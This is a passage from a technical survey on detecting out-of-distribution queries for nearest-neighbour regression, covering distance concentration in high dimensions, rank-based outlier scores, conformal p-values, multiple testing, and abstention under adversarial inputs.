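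Simulations by Zimek and colleagues show the same pattern. They drew points from uniform and normal distributions in up to 1,000 dimensions and added one outlier to each dataset. The outlier was at 0.9 in every feature for the uniform data, which ranged from 0 to 1, and at 2σ in every feature for the normal data. At 1,000 dimensions, even the closest ordinary point was farther from the outlier than any two ordinary points were from each other. The distance to the 50th neighbour and LOF both separated the outlier clearly. However, when the outlier was unusual in too few of 100 features, its LOF score fell within the range of the ordinary points' scores. *Generalized and Efficient Outlier Detection for Spatial, Temporal, and High-Dimensional Data Mining* (Schubert, 2013) describes the simulations in more detail.

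These results changed the emphasis of the argument. In 2008 Kriegel and two colleagues argued for using angles because distances deteriorate in high dimension. In 2012 Kriegel and one of those colleagues, Zimek, concluded with Erich Schubert that concentration in itself is "not the main problem". They still described angles as more stable than distances, but put more emphasis on the problem of irrelevant features. Schubert adds that the concentration proofs assume all points come from one distribution, so the data contain no true outliers to find.

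Concentration makes an absolute cut-off harder to choose. Zimek and colleagues warn that a score may rank points well even when its values are almost identical. With 1,000 normal features and σ = 1, the typical distance to the records is 44.7 for an average query, and the standard deviation between queries is only 0.5. A cut-off of 43.2 would refuse nearly every ordinary query, while one of 46.2, only 7% higher, would accept nearly all of them (own calculations). A user could not guess a suitable cut-off, and it would change with every added feature.

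### Angiulli's proof

*CFOF* (Angiulli, 2019) defines an outlier score as concentrating if, for any fixed margin ε, the probability that a random point's score lies within a fraction ε of some reference score tends to 1 as d grows. Angiulli proves that the kth-neighbour distance, the mean neighbour distance and LOF concentrate when the features are independent and identically distributed.

For the kth-neighbour distance, the proof has four steps:

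1. The squared distance from a point to the mean, R², is a sum of d independent terms, so it is approximately normal. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its average.
2. The squared distance to the kth neighbour is R² + dσ² plus a correction that depends on k. The correction grows only as √d, so it becomes negligible beside the other terms.
3. Writing R² in terms of z gives a score of approximately σ√(2d + z√(d(κ − 1))). Here κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are: 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one.
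4. For a score to exceed the typical one by a fraction ε, z must be at least 2ε(2 + ε)√d/√(κ − 1). This bound grows without limit, so the share of points beyond it tends to zero. The same argument covers scores that are too low.

As dimension grows, the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours concentrates because each of the k distances does. LOF compares a point's distances to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. Both sets of distances concentrate, so their ratio approaches 1. Heavier tails slow this concentration.

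Step 4 also shows why concentration can help a refusal rule. For normal data with 100 features, a neighbour distance 10% above the typical one corresponds to z = 3.0, and about one ordinary point in 700 scores that high. With 1,000 features, the same 10% corresponds to z = 9.4, and practically no ordinary points score that high (own calculations). With so many features, even a small relative excess is strong evidence that the query comes from a different distribution. Angiulli's theorem covers only points from the same distribution as the records, so it does not limit the scores of other queries.

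He has no proof for ABOF, but he measured it on simulated data with 1,000 points and up to 10,000 features, using k = 50 for the neighbour scores. As the number of features grew, the mean and standard deviation of ABOF both fell by several orders of magnitude. The standard deviation fell faster, so ABOF concentrated too. If each of the d features has a fixed variance, ABOF falls roughly as d⁻³ (own derivation), so a cut-off chosen for 10 features would be about a billion times too high for 10,000.

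The scores from isolation forest, the method that did best in Gu and colleagues' tests, also concentrated as the number of features grew. On normally distributed data, the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean fell from 0.103 with one feature to 0.018 with 10,000. With 10,000 features, a point's score on uniformly distributed data was almost unrelated to its distance from the mean.

### A score based on ranks

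Angiulli's alternative, the concentration free outlier factor (CFOF), uses ranks instead of distances. The user chooses a share ϱ, such as 1%. A point's score is the smallest k′/n for which the point is among the k′ nearest neighbours of at least ϱn of the n points in the dataset.

To score a new query, a program could

1. compute its distance to every record;
2. find, for each record, the query's rank in that record's list of neighbours; and
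3. sort these ranks and divide the ϱn-th smallest by n.

This needs the sorted distances from each record to the others, which take a lot of memory. Angiulli's fast version estimates the ranks from a sample, so scoring a whole dataset takes time proportional to its size.

He proves that CFOF does not concentrate. When d is large, the score is approximately

Φ((z√(κ − 1) + 2Φ⁻¹(ϱ)) / √(κ + 3)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula does not contain d. For normal data and ϱ = 1%, a typical point scores 0.03 and a point with z = 3 scores 0.43. With 10,000 features, the same two points differ by only 1% in neighbour distance (own calculations).

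The wider spread makes the scores easier to read but does not improve the ranking within a single cluster. CFOF and the kth-neighbour distance both increase with z, so cut-offs that refuse the same share of ordinary queries refuse the same queries. The query displaced in 5 of 100 features still has a z of about 1, so neither test detects it.

CFOF has a clearer advantage when clusters differ in density. Moving a cluster or rescaling all its distances leaves the neighbour ranks within it unchanged, so its points do not get high scores merely because the cluster is sparse. However, the score cannot exceed 1. In the running example, with three points required, it is 1 at both x = 20 and x = 1000, so it does not indicate how far away the query is.

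### Hubs

The formula for typical distances also explains why some records appear among the neighbours of far more points than others. A record close to the mean has a small R, so it is slightly closer than average to every other point. When distances are nearly equal, this small difference puts it on many neighbour lists. Such records are called hubs, and those that appear on very few lists are called antihubs.

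With 10,000 records, k = 50 and a very large number of normally distributed features, a record appears on 50 nearest-neighbour lists on average. Angiulli's formula gives only about 8 appearances for a record with z = 0, about 400 for one with z = −2, and practically none for one with z = 2 (own calculations). An error in a hub's recorded value would therefore affect many regression estimates.

Hubness also undermines scores that treat a point as an outlier if it rarely appears in other points' neighbour lists. In Angiulli's simulations with 100 or more features, this kind of score was close to its most extreme value for the vast majority of points. Zimek and colleagues note that antihubs can be far from most other points without being unusual. They also cite Low and colleagues, who found that hubs can occur in low-dimensional data and don't always occur in high-dimensional data.

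### Benchmarks of angle and distance scores

Real features are neither independent nor identically distributed, so the calculations need a check against real data. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, built 25,685 test problems from 19 public datasets with at most 200 features each. They drew ordinary points and anomalies from different classes, or from low and high values in regression data, and varied how rare, clustered and hard to distinguish the anomalies were.

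They also added irrelevant features, each filled with values drawn at random from an existing feature. At the highest level, they added enough to double the average distance between points, which takes about three irrelevant features for every original one. Their angle score was the variance of the angles among a point's nearest neighbours, without ABOF's distance weights.

The table gives typical AUCs, which I converted from the logit-scale averages that Emmott and colleagues report. They left out the 41% of problems on which no method clearly beat chance.

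| Method | All problems | No irrelevant features added | Many added | Tightly clustered anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle variance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| LOF | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Isolation forest | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The angle score and LOF tied overall. The angle score did better on the original features and on clustered anomalies, but its performance fell more than LOF's when irrelevant features were added. If angles were more robust in high dimension, we would expect the opposite. Some of the drop may come from poorly chosen neighbours, since the angle score's neighbours were chosen by distance.

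Emmott and colleagues also compared each method with R, the plain distance to the mean. The average improvement in AUC over R was only about 7% for the angle score, about 8% for LOF and about 11% for isolation forest. The choice of dataset affected AUC more than the choice of method did. In a statistical model of the AUCs, leaving out the dataset reduced the explained variance by 24 percentage points, and leaving out the method reduced it by 5.

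A second large comparison, by Campos and colleagues, did include the kth-neighbour distance. *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Zimek, 2016) summarises its results for 12 methods on 23 datasets. The datasets had 5 to more than 1,500 features, and the researchers prepared about 1,000 variants of them. They tried every k from 1 to 100 and used each method's best k on each dataset. LOF was significantly better than FastABOD at the 95% level, while the kth-neighbour distance and FastABOD did not differ significantly.

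Finding the best k requires labelled anomalies, so the method would probably do worse in practice. Campos and colleagues tested only the neighbour version of ABOF, so neither benchmark covers the exact score over all pairs. Still, neither gives a reason to prefer angles to distances just because the data have many features. A distance score is therefore the simpler default for a regression program.

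### Removing irrelevant features

The most direct remedy is to drop irrelevant features before measuring distances. The selection need not be perfect. If the program discards 80 of the 95 uninformative features in the earlier example, the query's R² rises from 1.1 to 2.4 standard deviations above average. Schubert also expects an improvement as long as the selection keeps most of the useful features and removes some of the others. Giving irrelevant features less weight in the distance has a similar effect.

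Regression has an advantage here over ordinary outlier detection, because the recorded values show which features are useful for prediction. But a feature can look irrelevant only because it hardly varied in the records. If every home in the data has mains electricity, electricity supply does not help predict the price, and a program that drops this feature cannot detect a home without mains electricity. A program may therefore need to keep some features for the refusal test that it leaves out of the estimate.

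Learned embeddings can also reduce irrelevant variation, but they carry the same risk. Zimek and colleagues expect a single reduction of all the data, such as projection onto its principal components, to fail when different outliers are unusual in different features.

### Searching subsets of features

Subspace methods look for outliers in subsets of the features. With 100 features there are about 10^30 subsets, so no program can check them all, and checking many creates false alarms. Checking features one at a time also creates false alarms. An ordinary point with 100 independent normal features has a 24% chance of lying more than 3σ from the mean in at least one of them, and with 1,000 features the chance is 93%.

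Larger subsets make this worse. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features out of 100. For an ordinary query, about 94,000 of these subsets would have a sum of squared deviations at least as large as that of five features displaced by 2σ (own calculation). Searching for the most extreme subset therefore cannot identify the displaced query. The program needs some other basis for examining those five features in particular.

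Several methods choose the subsets from the structure of the data:

- Feature bagging, by Lazarevic and Kumar, runs a detector such as LOF on random subsets containing at least half of the features and combines the scores. Schubert warns that scores from subsets of different sizes are not always comparable.
- SOD, by Kriegel and colleagues, takes a reference set of points similar to the query, which may lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace. It then measures how far the query deviates from that subspace.
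- HiCS, by Keller and colleagues, looks for subsets whose features depend strongly on one another and averages the LOF scores from those subsets. This can reveal a query that breaks a relation between features although each value is ordinary by itself.

SOD needs suitable neighbours to choose the right features, but it also needs the right features to find those neighbours. It reduces this problem by counting two points as similar if they share many of their nearest neighbours, even when the distances differ little. HiCS chooses its feature subsets without using the query, which suits a refusal rule because a program could use the records to select a few subsets in advance and then apply the same tests to every query.

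### Low intrinsic dimension

Many datasets have fewer independent sources of variation than features. A hundred sensors on one machine may respond mainly to its speed, load and temperature. Angiulli notes that results for independent features also apply to dependent ones if d is replaced by the number of degrees of freedom. Distances between the sensor readings may therefore concentrate no more than they would in three dimensions.

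Schubert cautions that there is no generally accepted way to measure intrinsic dimension in practice. For a single, roughly normal cluster, one simple estimate uses the squared distances between random pairs of records:

2 × (mean of the squared distances)² / (variance of the squared distances).

With d independent features of equal variance, this gives d, and copying every feature does not change the result (own derivation). A result far below the number of features suggests that distances concentrate less than the feature count implies.

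Low intrinsic dimension can also make it easy to detect a query that breaks a relation between features. In the earlier example, the records lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and the query is (0, 10). The nearest record is five times as far from the query as adjacent records are from each other. Copying each feature 50 times gives 100 features and multiplies every distance by about 7, so the ratio is still five.

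## Choosing the cut-off for refusal

Distance and angle tests both need a cut-off, and when the data has many features, a user cannot guess a suitable one. Users normally compute the scores of ordinary inputs and set the cut-off near the top of that range.

### A percentile of ordinary scores

The user sets aside some records as calibration records, scores each one against the remaining records, and uses a high percentile of those scores, such as the 95th, as the cut-off. If the program refuses every query that scores above the 95th percentile, it will falsely refuse about 5% of queries that come from the same distribution as the records.

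A calibration record must be left out of its own neighbour search. Otherwise it counts as its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0, and the record counted as its third neighbour is actually its second. In the running example, scoring each record against all eleven gives a third-neighbour distance of 1 for nine records and 2 for the two at the ends. The 80th percentile is then 1, and this cut-off refuses every query except the whole numbers from 1 to 9. If each record is left out of its own search, the distance is 2 for the same nine records and 3 for the two at the ends. The 80th percentile is then 2, and this cut-off accepts every query from 0 to 10.

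The mistake also matters in large datasets. With k = 3 and records scattered evenly at random, it raises the rate of false refusals from the intended 5% to about 15%, whatever the number of features (own calculation, ignoring edges). With k = 1, every record scores 0, so the program refuses all queries except exact repeats of a record.

Zhao and Saligrama (2009), in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, use leave-one-out distances of this kind. They compute the share of records whose kth-neighbour distance is at least as large as the query's, and call the query an anomaly if the share is at most α, the false-alarm rate the user will tolerate. They prove that, in a version that splits the records in half, the share converges to an ideal value as the number of records grows. If anomalies are spread evenly over the input space, a test based on that ideal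 value detects as many of them as is possible at its false-alarm rate.

With few records, the rule can refuse ordinary queries more often than α implies. The query at x = 20 has a third-neighbour distance of 12, larger than any record's, so its share is 0/11 = 0 and the rule would refuse it even at α = 0.1%. But a query from the same distribution as the 11 records would be the most isolated of the twelve points about one time in twelve.

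### The conformal p-value

Counting the query among the scores corrects the overconfidence. With n calibration scores, the conformal p-value of a query q is

p(q) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the query's) / (n + 1),

and the program refuses when p(q) ≤ α. For an ordinary query, the probability of refusal is then at most α. The proof has three steps:

1. Put the query's score together with the n calibration scores. For each of these n + 1 scores, compute the share of all n + 1 that are at least as large. For the query, this share is p(q).
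2. Consider the scores whose share is at most α, and take the smallest of them. All the others in this group are at least as large, so the group has at most α(n + 1) members.
3. An ordinary query is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 places, so the chance that it belongs to the group is at most α.

*Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (2026) gives a similar short proof that also covers ties. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the procedure as a permutation test of whether a new point is an outlier relative to the others.

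Step 3 assumes that the calibration records and the query are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of that distribution or the number of features. Drift breaks the exchangeability assumption, as it did in Hsieh's river data, where far more than 5% of later inputs exceeded a 95th-percentile cut-off.

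The conformal rule sets the cut-off at a slightly adjusted percentile of the calibration scores. The program refuses a query exactly when its score exceeds the mth largest calibration score, where m is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 199 calibration scores and α = 5%, the cut-off is the tenth largest.

### How many records a refusal takes

In the running example, the eleven leave-one-out distances give these p-values (own calculations):

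| Query | Third-neighbour distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 12/12 = 1 |
| 11 | 3 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| 12 | 4 | 1/12 = 0.083 |
| 20 | 12 | 1/12 = 0.083 |
| 1000 | 992 | 1/12 = 0.083 |

The smallest possible p-value with n records is 1/(n + 1). With eleven records that is 1/12, or about 8%, so a test at the 5% level never refuses a query, even one at x = 1000. The 5% level needs at least 19 records, and the 1% level needs at least 99. A user with eleven records could accept a 10% level, which refuses every query above 11 or below −1, or could rely on outside knowledge, such as a critical distance derived from a known slope.

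Another option is to assume more about the scores. In *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data*, Talagala, Hyndman and Smith-Miles (2019) define an anomaly as a point separated from the typical data by a large gap. Their *stray* algorithm sets its threshold using extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. This threshold can exceed the largest observed score, but setting it still requires enough data. In one of their examples, an earlier algorithm condensed 1,001 points into 15 representatives before computing its threshold, which made it miss an obvious outlier.

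### Leave-one-out scores are an approximation

The proof requires the program to treat the query and the calibration records alike. Scoring both against a separate set of records meets this requirement, but those records can't then be used for calibration. Leave-one-out scoring uses every record for both purposes, but it treats the query slightly differently because it compares the query with n records and each record with only n − 1. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) therefore calls such p-values heuristic approximations without a finite-sample proof.

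The exact procedure for a full dataset adds the query to the records and computes all n + 1 leave-one-out scores. Adding the query at 20 changes nothing, because 20 is not among any record's three nearest neighbours. Adding the query at 11 reduces the score of the record at 10 from 3 to 2, and the p-value falls from 3/12 to 2/12.

When the score is the distance to the kth neighbour, the limit on false refusals still holds under the leave-one-out approximation (own derivation). Adding a point can never move a record's kth neighbour further away, so the exact calibration scores are never larger than the leave-one-out ones, and the leave-one-out p-value is never smaller than the exact one. The same is true of the mean distance. It may not hold for LOF or the angle scores, which an added point can raise or lower.

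The exact version also takes little computation when the score is the kth-neighbour distance. The program stores each record's distances to its (k − 1)th and kth neighbours. If the query is closer to a record than its kth neighbour is, the record's new score is the larger of its (k − 1)th distance and its distance to the query. Otherwise the score stays the same.

Reusing the records helps most when data are scarce. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared leave-one-out scoring with a split for a nearest-neighbour detector on four small datasets. On the smallest, with 223 points, the share of outliers detected rose from 7% with the split to 60% with leave-one-out scoring. On the largest, with 683, it rose from 35% to 77%. The average share of false alarms among the flagged points stayed below the 10% target on all four datasets.

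### The rate for one particular calibration set

The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a user usually has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result for the false-refusal rate that one calibration set produces. If the scores have no ties and the program computes them against separate records, this rate follows a Beta(m, n + 1 − m) distribution, where m is again α(n + 1) rounded down.

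With 19 calibration scores and α = 5%, the refusal rate averages 5% but has a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. The rate's standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points with 199 scores and 0.5 with 1,999 (own calculations).

A user who wants 90% confidence that the false-refusal rate is at most 5% can set the cut-off at the highest calibration score and refuse only queries that score above it. This requires at least 45 calibration scores, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1 (own calculation). Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, they are valid at every significance level at once. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

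### Missed outliers

The guarantee limits false refusals but not missed outliers. A score drawn at random would also satisfy it, even though the program would then refuse only 5% of outliers, the same rate as for ordinary queries.

A sensible score can also miss outliers. In the example without the records at 4, 5 and 6, the query at 5 has a third-neighbour distance of 3. Four of the eight remaining records, those at the ends and beside the gap, also have a leave-one-out distance of 3. The query's p-value is therefore 5/9 = 0.56 (own calculation), and no reasonable significance level would lead to refusal.

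Outliers among the calibration records make this worse, because their high scores raise queries' p-values. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses this effect. If the running example contains a stray record at 20, that record scores 12. A query at 21 also scores 12, and the stray record raises its p-value from 0.083 to 0.15 (own calculation), so a 10% rule that would have refused the query now accepts it.

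Any limit on missed outliers needs an assumption about where outliers lie. Gu and colleagues assume that ordinary points and anomalies occupy regions that do not overlap. Whether neighbour distances can then separate the two depends on how far apart the regions are, how probability is spread within them, and how closely distances in the sample match those in the underlying distribution. A close match is harder to achieve for new queries. Gu and colleagues' bound on the sampling error grows with the number of features if the query can be anywhere, but not if it is one of the sample's own points.

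A practical way to check the cut-off is to withhold a whole group of records, such as one district's houses, and count how many the program refuses. This measures detection only for outliers that resemble the withheld group.

### Testing many queries

At a 5% level, a program that receives 1,000 queries will refuse about 50 ordinary ones. If ten of the queries are outliers and the program detects them all, about 83% of its refusals are false (own calculation). The false discovery rate is the average of this share over repetitions.

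The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of refusals that are mistaken. For m queries, the program sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest j for which the jth p-value is at most jα/m, and refuses the j queries with the smallest p-values.

The p-values of different queries are dependent because they are computed from the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average over calibration sets.

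The dependence between the p-values does invalidate Fisher's test, which adds up their logarithms to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the test at a nominal 5% level gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. The false alarm rate approaches 50% as the batch grows relative to the calibration set. Bates and colleagues give a corrected formula.

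The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a large calibration set. It can refuse ten queries out of 1,000 at a 10% false discovery rate only if their p-values are at most 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration scores. The user must also choose the target rate, α, in advance. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper limits on the share of refusals that are false. These limits hold for all cut-offs at once, so the user can choose one after seeing the results.

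For regression, the false-refusal rate per query is often more useful than the false discovery rate, because each false refusal loses one estimate and the program can apply the rule to queries one at a time. The false discovery rate matters more when someone has to investigate every refusal.

### Combining a distance test and an angle test

A program that refuses when either of two tests rejects the query at the 5% level can wrongly refuse up to 10% of the queries it should answer. Running each test at 2.5% keeps the total to at most 5%, however the tests are related. This is equivalent to doubling the smaller p-value and comparing it with 5%, so the program needs 39 calibration scores instead of 19.

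Adding the angle test can weaken the evidence that a query is far from the data. In the running example, the query at 20 has a resultant length of 1, but so do the records at 0 and 10 when each is left out, so the angle test gives p = 3/12. The distance test gives p = 1/12, and the combined p-value is 2/12, twice that of the distance test alone.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives a rule for combining any number K of scores. The rule sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and refuses the query if, for at least one i, the ith smallest is at most αi/(K·C(K)), where C(K) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K allows for dependence between the tests. With two tests and α = 5%, the program refuses if one p-value is at most 1.7% or both are at most 3.3%. It can therefore refuse a query that looks only moderately unusual on both tests.

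Fisher's method is another way to combine tests. *CODiT* (2022) uses it in a time-series detector to combine several p-values for one input. If two p-values are independent and their product is t, the combined p-value is t(1 − ln t). Distance and angle scores often are not independent, because for a single cluster with many features, both depend on the query's distance from the mean. If the two p-values were always equal, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% would refuse 9.3% of ordinary queries (own calculation), which is close to the doubled rate it was meant to avoid.

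The best option is usually to merge the scores before calibration. The program could divide each score by its typical value in a separate set of records, take the larger result as a single score, and compute one conformal p-value from it. The guarantee still applies because the program computes this score the same way for calibration records and queries. The cut-off also adapts to how often the tests agree. If they always agree, each effectively runs at 5%, and if they are independent and equally likely to trigger a refusal, each runs at about 2.5%.

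### Queries chosen by an adversary

An adversary who picks queries to cause errors breaks exchangeability, so the p-value is no longer valid for those queries. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies whether a nearest-neighbour rule can still be safe if it refuses distant queries.

The setting is classification, where the program predicts a category instead of a number. The rule measures distances using d features learned by a neural network. A change to the original input too small for a person to notice can move those features a long way. In the assumed attack, the adversary can move the features any distance, but only within a randomly chosen subspace of dimension s, such as a line when s = 1. The correct category stays the same.

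If a classifier cannot refuse to answer, then for at least one category the adversary succeeds on nearly every example with a probability of nearly one half. The proof uses a very large ball around the data. The classifier assigns every point in the ball to some category, so at least one category fills no more than half of it. A random move from an example of that category therefore lands in a different category about half the time.

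With refusal, the program returns the category of the nearest record if it is closer than a threshold τ, and "don't know" otherwise. To cause an error, the adversary must now come within τ of a record of the wrong category. Let r be the distance from the original query to the nearest such record, and n the number of records. If τ is small enough compared with r, the probability of an error is at most

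n · (cτ / (r√(1 − s/d)))^(d − s),

where c is a constant. The bound shrinks quickly as d grows, because a random line is very unlikely to pass close to a given point in high dimension. If a record is 10τ away, the chance that a random line through the query comes within τ of it is about 1 in 200 in three dimensions, and about 1 in 4 billion in ten (own calculations).

A smaller τ makes errors rarer but refusals more common. A second theorem shows that most ordinary inputs will have a record within τ, and so will not be refused, if balls of radius τ/2 cover most of each category and each ball is likely enough to contain a record.

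Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 512 features and an adversary restricted to a random line. In some runs they also deleted every training record that was closer than a distance σ to a record of another category. With features trained on labelled images, they found:

| Rule | Ordinary images refused | Errors on ordinary images | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
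| Linear classifier, no refusal | 0% | 5.6% | 100% |
| τ = 3, no deletion | 0.0% | 5.7% | 60.5% |
| τ = 2, no deletion | 0.0% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| τ = 3, σ = 3 | 10.6% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| τ = 2, σ = 2 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.8% |

Refusal alone helped, but combining it with deleting records near other categories helped most. The drawback of a small τ is clearer for features trained without labels. Without deleting any records, reducing τ from 3 to 2 cut errors under attack from 40.7% to 26.2% but raised refusals of ordinary images from 2.2% to 28.7%. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove for two categories that a trade-off of this kind exists however the refusal region is chosen.

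The theorem depends on the direction of the move being random. An adversary who could move the features in any direction would place the query on a record of the wrong category. The theorem also assumes that the move leaves the right answer unchanged, which is rarely true when a regression program works with the original inputs. In that case, the earlier bound on the bias, L·D, is more useful because it holds even for a query that an adversary chooses. An absolute limit on distance therefore gives some protection, but only if the user knows L, the steepest slope of the function.

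### Guarantees for arbitrary queries

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the adversary to choose any test inputs, but assumes that the true yes-or-no labels follow a function from a known class of limited complexity. Complexity here means the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The program also receives all the test inputs, without labels, before it answers any.

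It needs the whole batch because an adversary can find a single input that the program gets wrong and submit it thousands of times. Each copy looks ordinary, and only the repetition is suspicious. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a function h from the class that fits the training labels.
2. Look for another function in the class that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs not yet rejected.
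3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2 until no such function remains.

The true function is a candidate in step 2, so if h were still wrong on many accepted test inputs, the search would find a disagreement and continue. Few errors can therefore remain when it stops. The algorithm never rejects a training input, which implies that it rejects few new inputs from the same distribution.

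With n training and n test inputs and VC dimension d, the error rate and the false-refusal rate are each at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10, this is about 17% with 10,000 inputs of each kind and 2% with a million (own calculations). Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, since for some classes the sum of the two rates must be at least proportional to √(d/n).

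The guarantee does not cover nearest-neighbour prediction. With k = 1, a nearest-neighbour rule can reproduce any labelling of its records, so its VC dimension is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) comes closer to regression. Its method assigns a fixed penalty to each refusal and chooses the refusals that minimise the worst possible loss over all functions that fit the training data. For linear regression with n training and n test inputs, the expected loss is at most the penalty for one refusal times the statistical distance between the training and test distributions, plus a term that shrinks as (log n)/√n. The statistical distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. But this bound requires the true function to be linear, an assumption that users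 of nearest-neighbour regression generally want to avoid.

Later work made the original approach more practical to compute. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms whose running time stays manageable as the number of features grows, for basic classes such as linear classifiers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method in which the user sets a limit η on the false-refusal rate. Its error bound is proportional to 1/η, so halving η doubles the bound.

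Many programs must respond to each query as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model for this case, in which an adversary can insert any number of queries into a stream of ordinary ones. Every mistake counts against the program, but a refusal counts against it only if the query was ordinary. The program learns the true label after each query.

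*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) largely settles which guarantees are possible in this model. If the program knows the distribution of ordinary queries, the paper's algorithm makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two false refusals over a million queries with d = 10 (own calculation from the paper's bound).

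The guarantees are much weaker when the program doesn't know the distribution. For an adversary that fixes the inserted queries in advance, Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, kept both mistakes and false refusals to roughly T^(3/4) for T queries. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to about √(dT) and proved that no algorithm can improve on that rate for every class of VC dimension d. For a million queries and d = 10, √(dT) is about 3,200, ignoring constant factors. If the adversary can react to the program's answers, Blanchard and colleagues have comparable guarantees only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

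## Refusing for noise and refusing for distance

Distance and angle tests cannot detect queries whose neighbours have widely scattered values. Most research on regression with a reject option focuses on these queries. The standard rule there is to refuse where the values are noisy, regardless of how far the query is from the data.

### The cost of a refusal

In the standard model, which C. K. Chow introduced for classification in 1970, the penalty is a fixed λ when the program refuses and the expected squared error when it answers. A user who can tolerate a typical error of at most 20 would set λ = 20² = 400.

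Suppose the values at an input x have mean f(x) and noise variance σ²(x). If the program answers with a number c, its expected squared error is

E[(Y − c)²] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − c)².

The best answer is c = f(x), which has an expected loss of σ²(x). Refusing has a loss of λ. The ideal rule is therefore to answer f(x) where σ²(x) < λ and refuse otherwise.

The term (f(x) − c)² disappears only because the ideal rule uses the true function. A real program uses an estimate, and far from the data this term can be much larger than the noise. The running example has no noise, so the ideal rule answers every query, even at x = 1000.

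The noise can be lowest where there are no records. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) give an example with inputs that are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a noise variance of 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². With λ = 1, the ideal rule answers only between −12.7 and −3.3, a range that contains fewer than one record in 1,000 (own calculations).

A user who knows the steepest slope L can include both terms in one rule. If the noise variance is the same at the query and its neighbours, the expected squared error of a plain average is at most

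σ²(1 + 1/k) + L²D²,

where D is the mean distance to the neighbours (own derivation). The program refuses when this bound reaches λ. For the exact values of the running example, with L = 20 and λ = 400, it refuses when D reaches 1. It therefore answers at 9, where D is 0.67, and refuses at 20, where D is 11.

### A neighbour rule with a fixed refusal rate

Zaoui, Denis and Hebiri (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, object that λ is hard to interpret and that a fixed λ can lead to any refusal rate. They instead let the user choose the refusal rate ε, based on how many cases people can handle. They prove that, if the noise variance varies continuously over the queries, the best rule refuses the share ε of queries with the highest noise variance.

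Their neighbour version has four steps:

1. Compute the usual neighbour average, f̂(x).
2. Estimate the noise variance as σ̂²(x) = (1/k) Σ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))², where the sum runs over the k neighbours. This compares each neighbour's value with the estimate at that neighbour's own position.
3. Compute σ̂² for a separate set of N inputs, and set the cut-off so that a share ε of them exceed it. These inputs need no recorded values, so they are usually easy to collect.
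4. Refuse a query if its σ̂² exceeds the cut-off.

Because σ̂² changes only when the set of neighbours changes, many inputs have the same score. Zaoui and colleagues break these ties by adding a tiny random number to each score.

The refusal rate differs from ε by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, even if the variance estimates are poor. Accuracy improves more slowly. At best, the extra loss compared with the ideal rule shrinks as n^(−2/(d+2)) for n records with d features. With ten features, halving it takes 64 times as many records (own calculation). The proof of this rate assumes that the density of records stays above some positive minimum everywhere a query can fall, which rules out queries far from the data.

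The experiments used 546 measurements of the toxicity of chemicals to a species of fish, with eight features, and 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise in decibels, with five. They also tested the method with random forests and support vector machines (SVMs) in place of neighbours. The table shows the mean squared error on the queries answered, averaged over 100 splits of the data.

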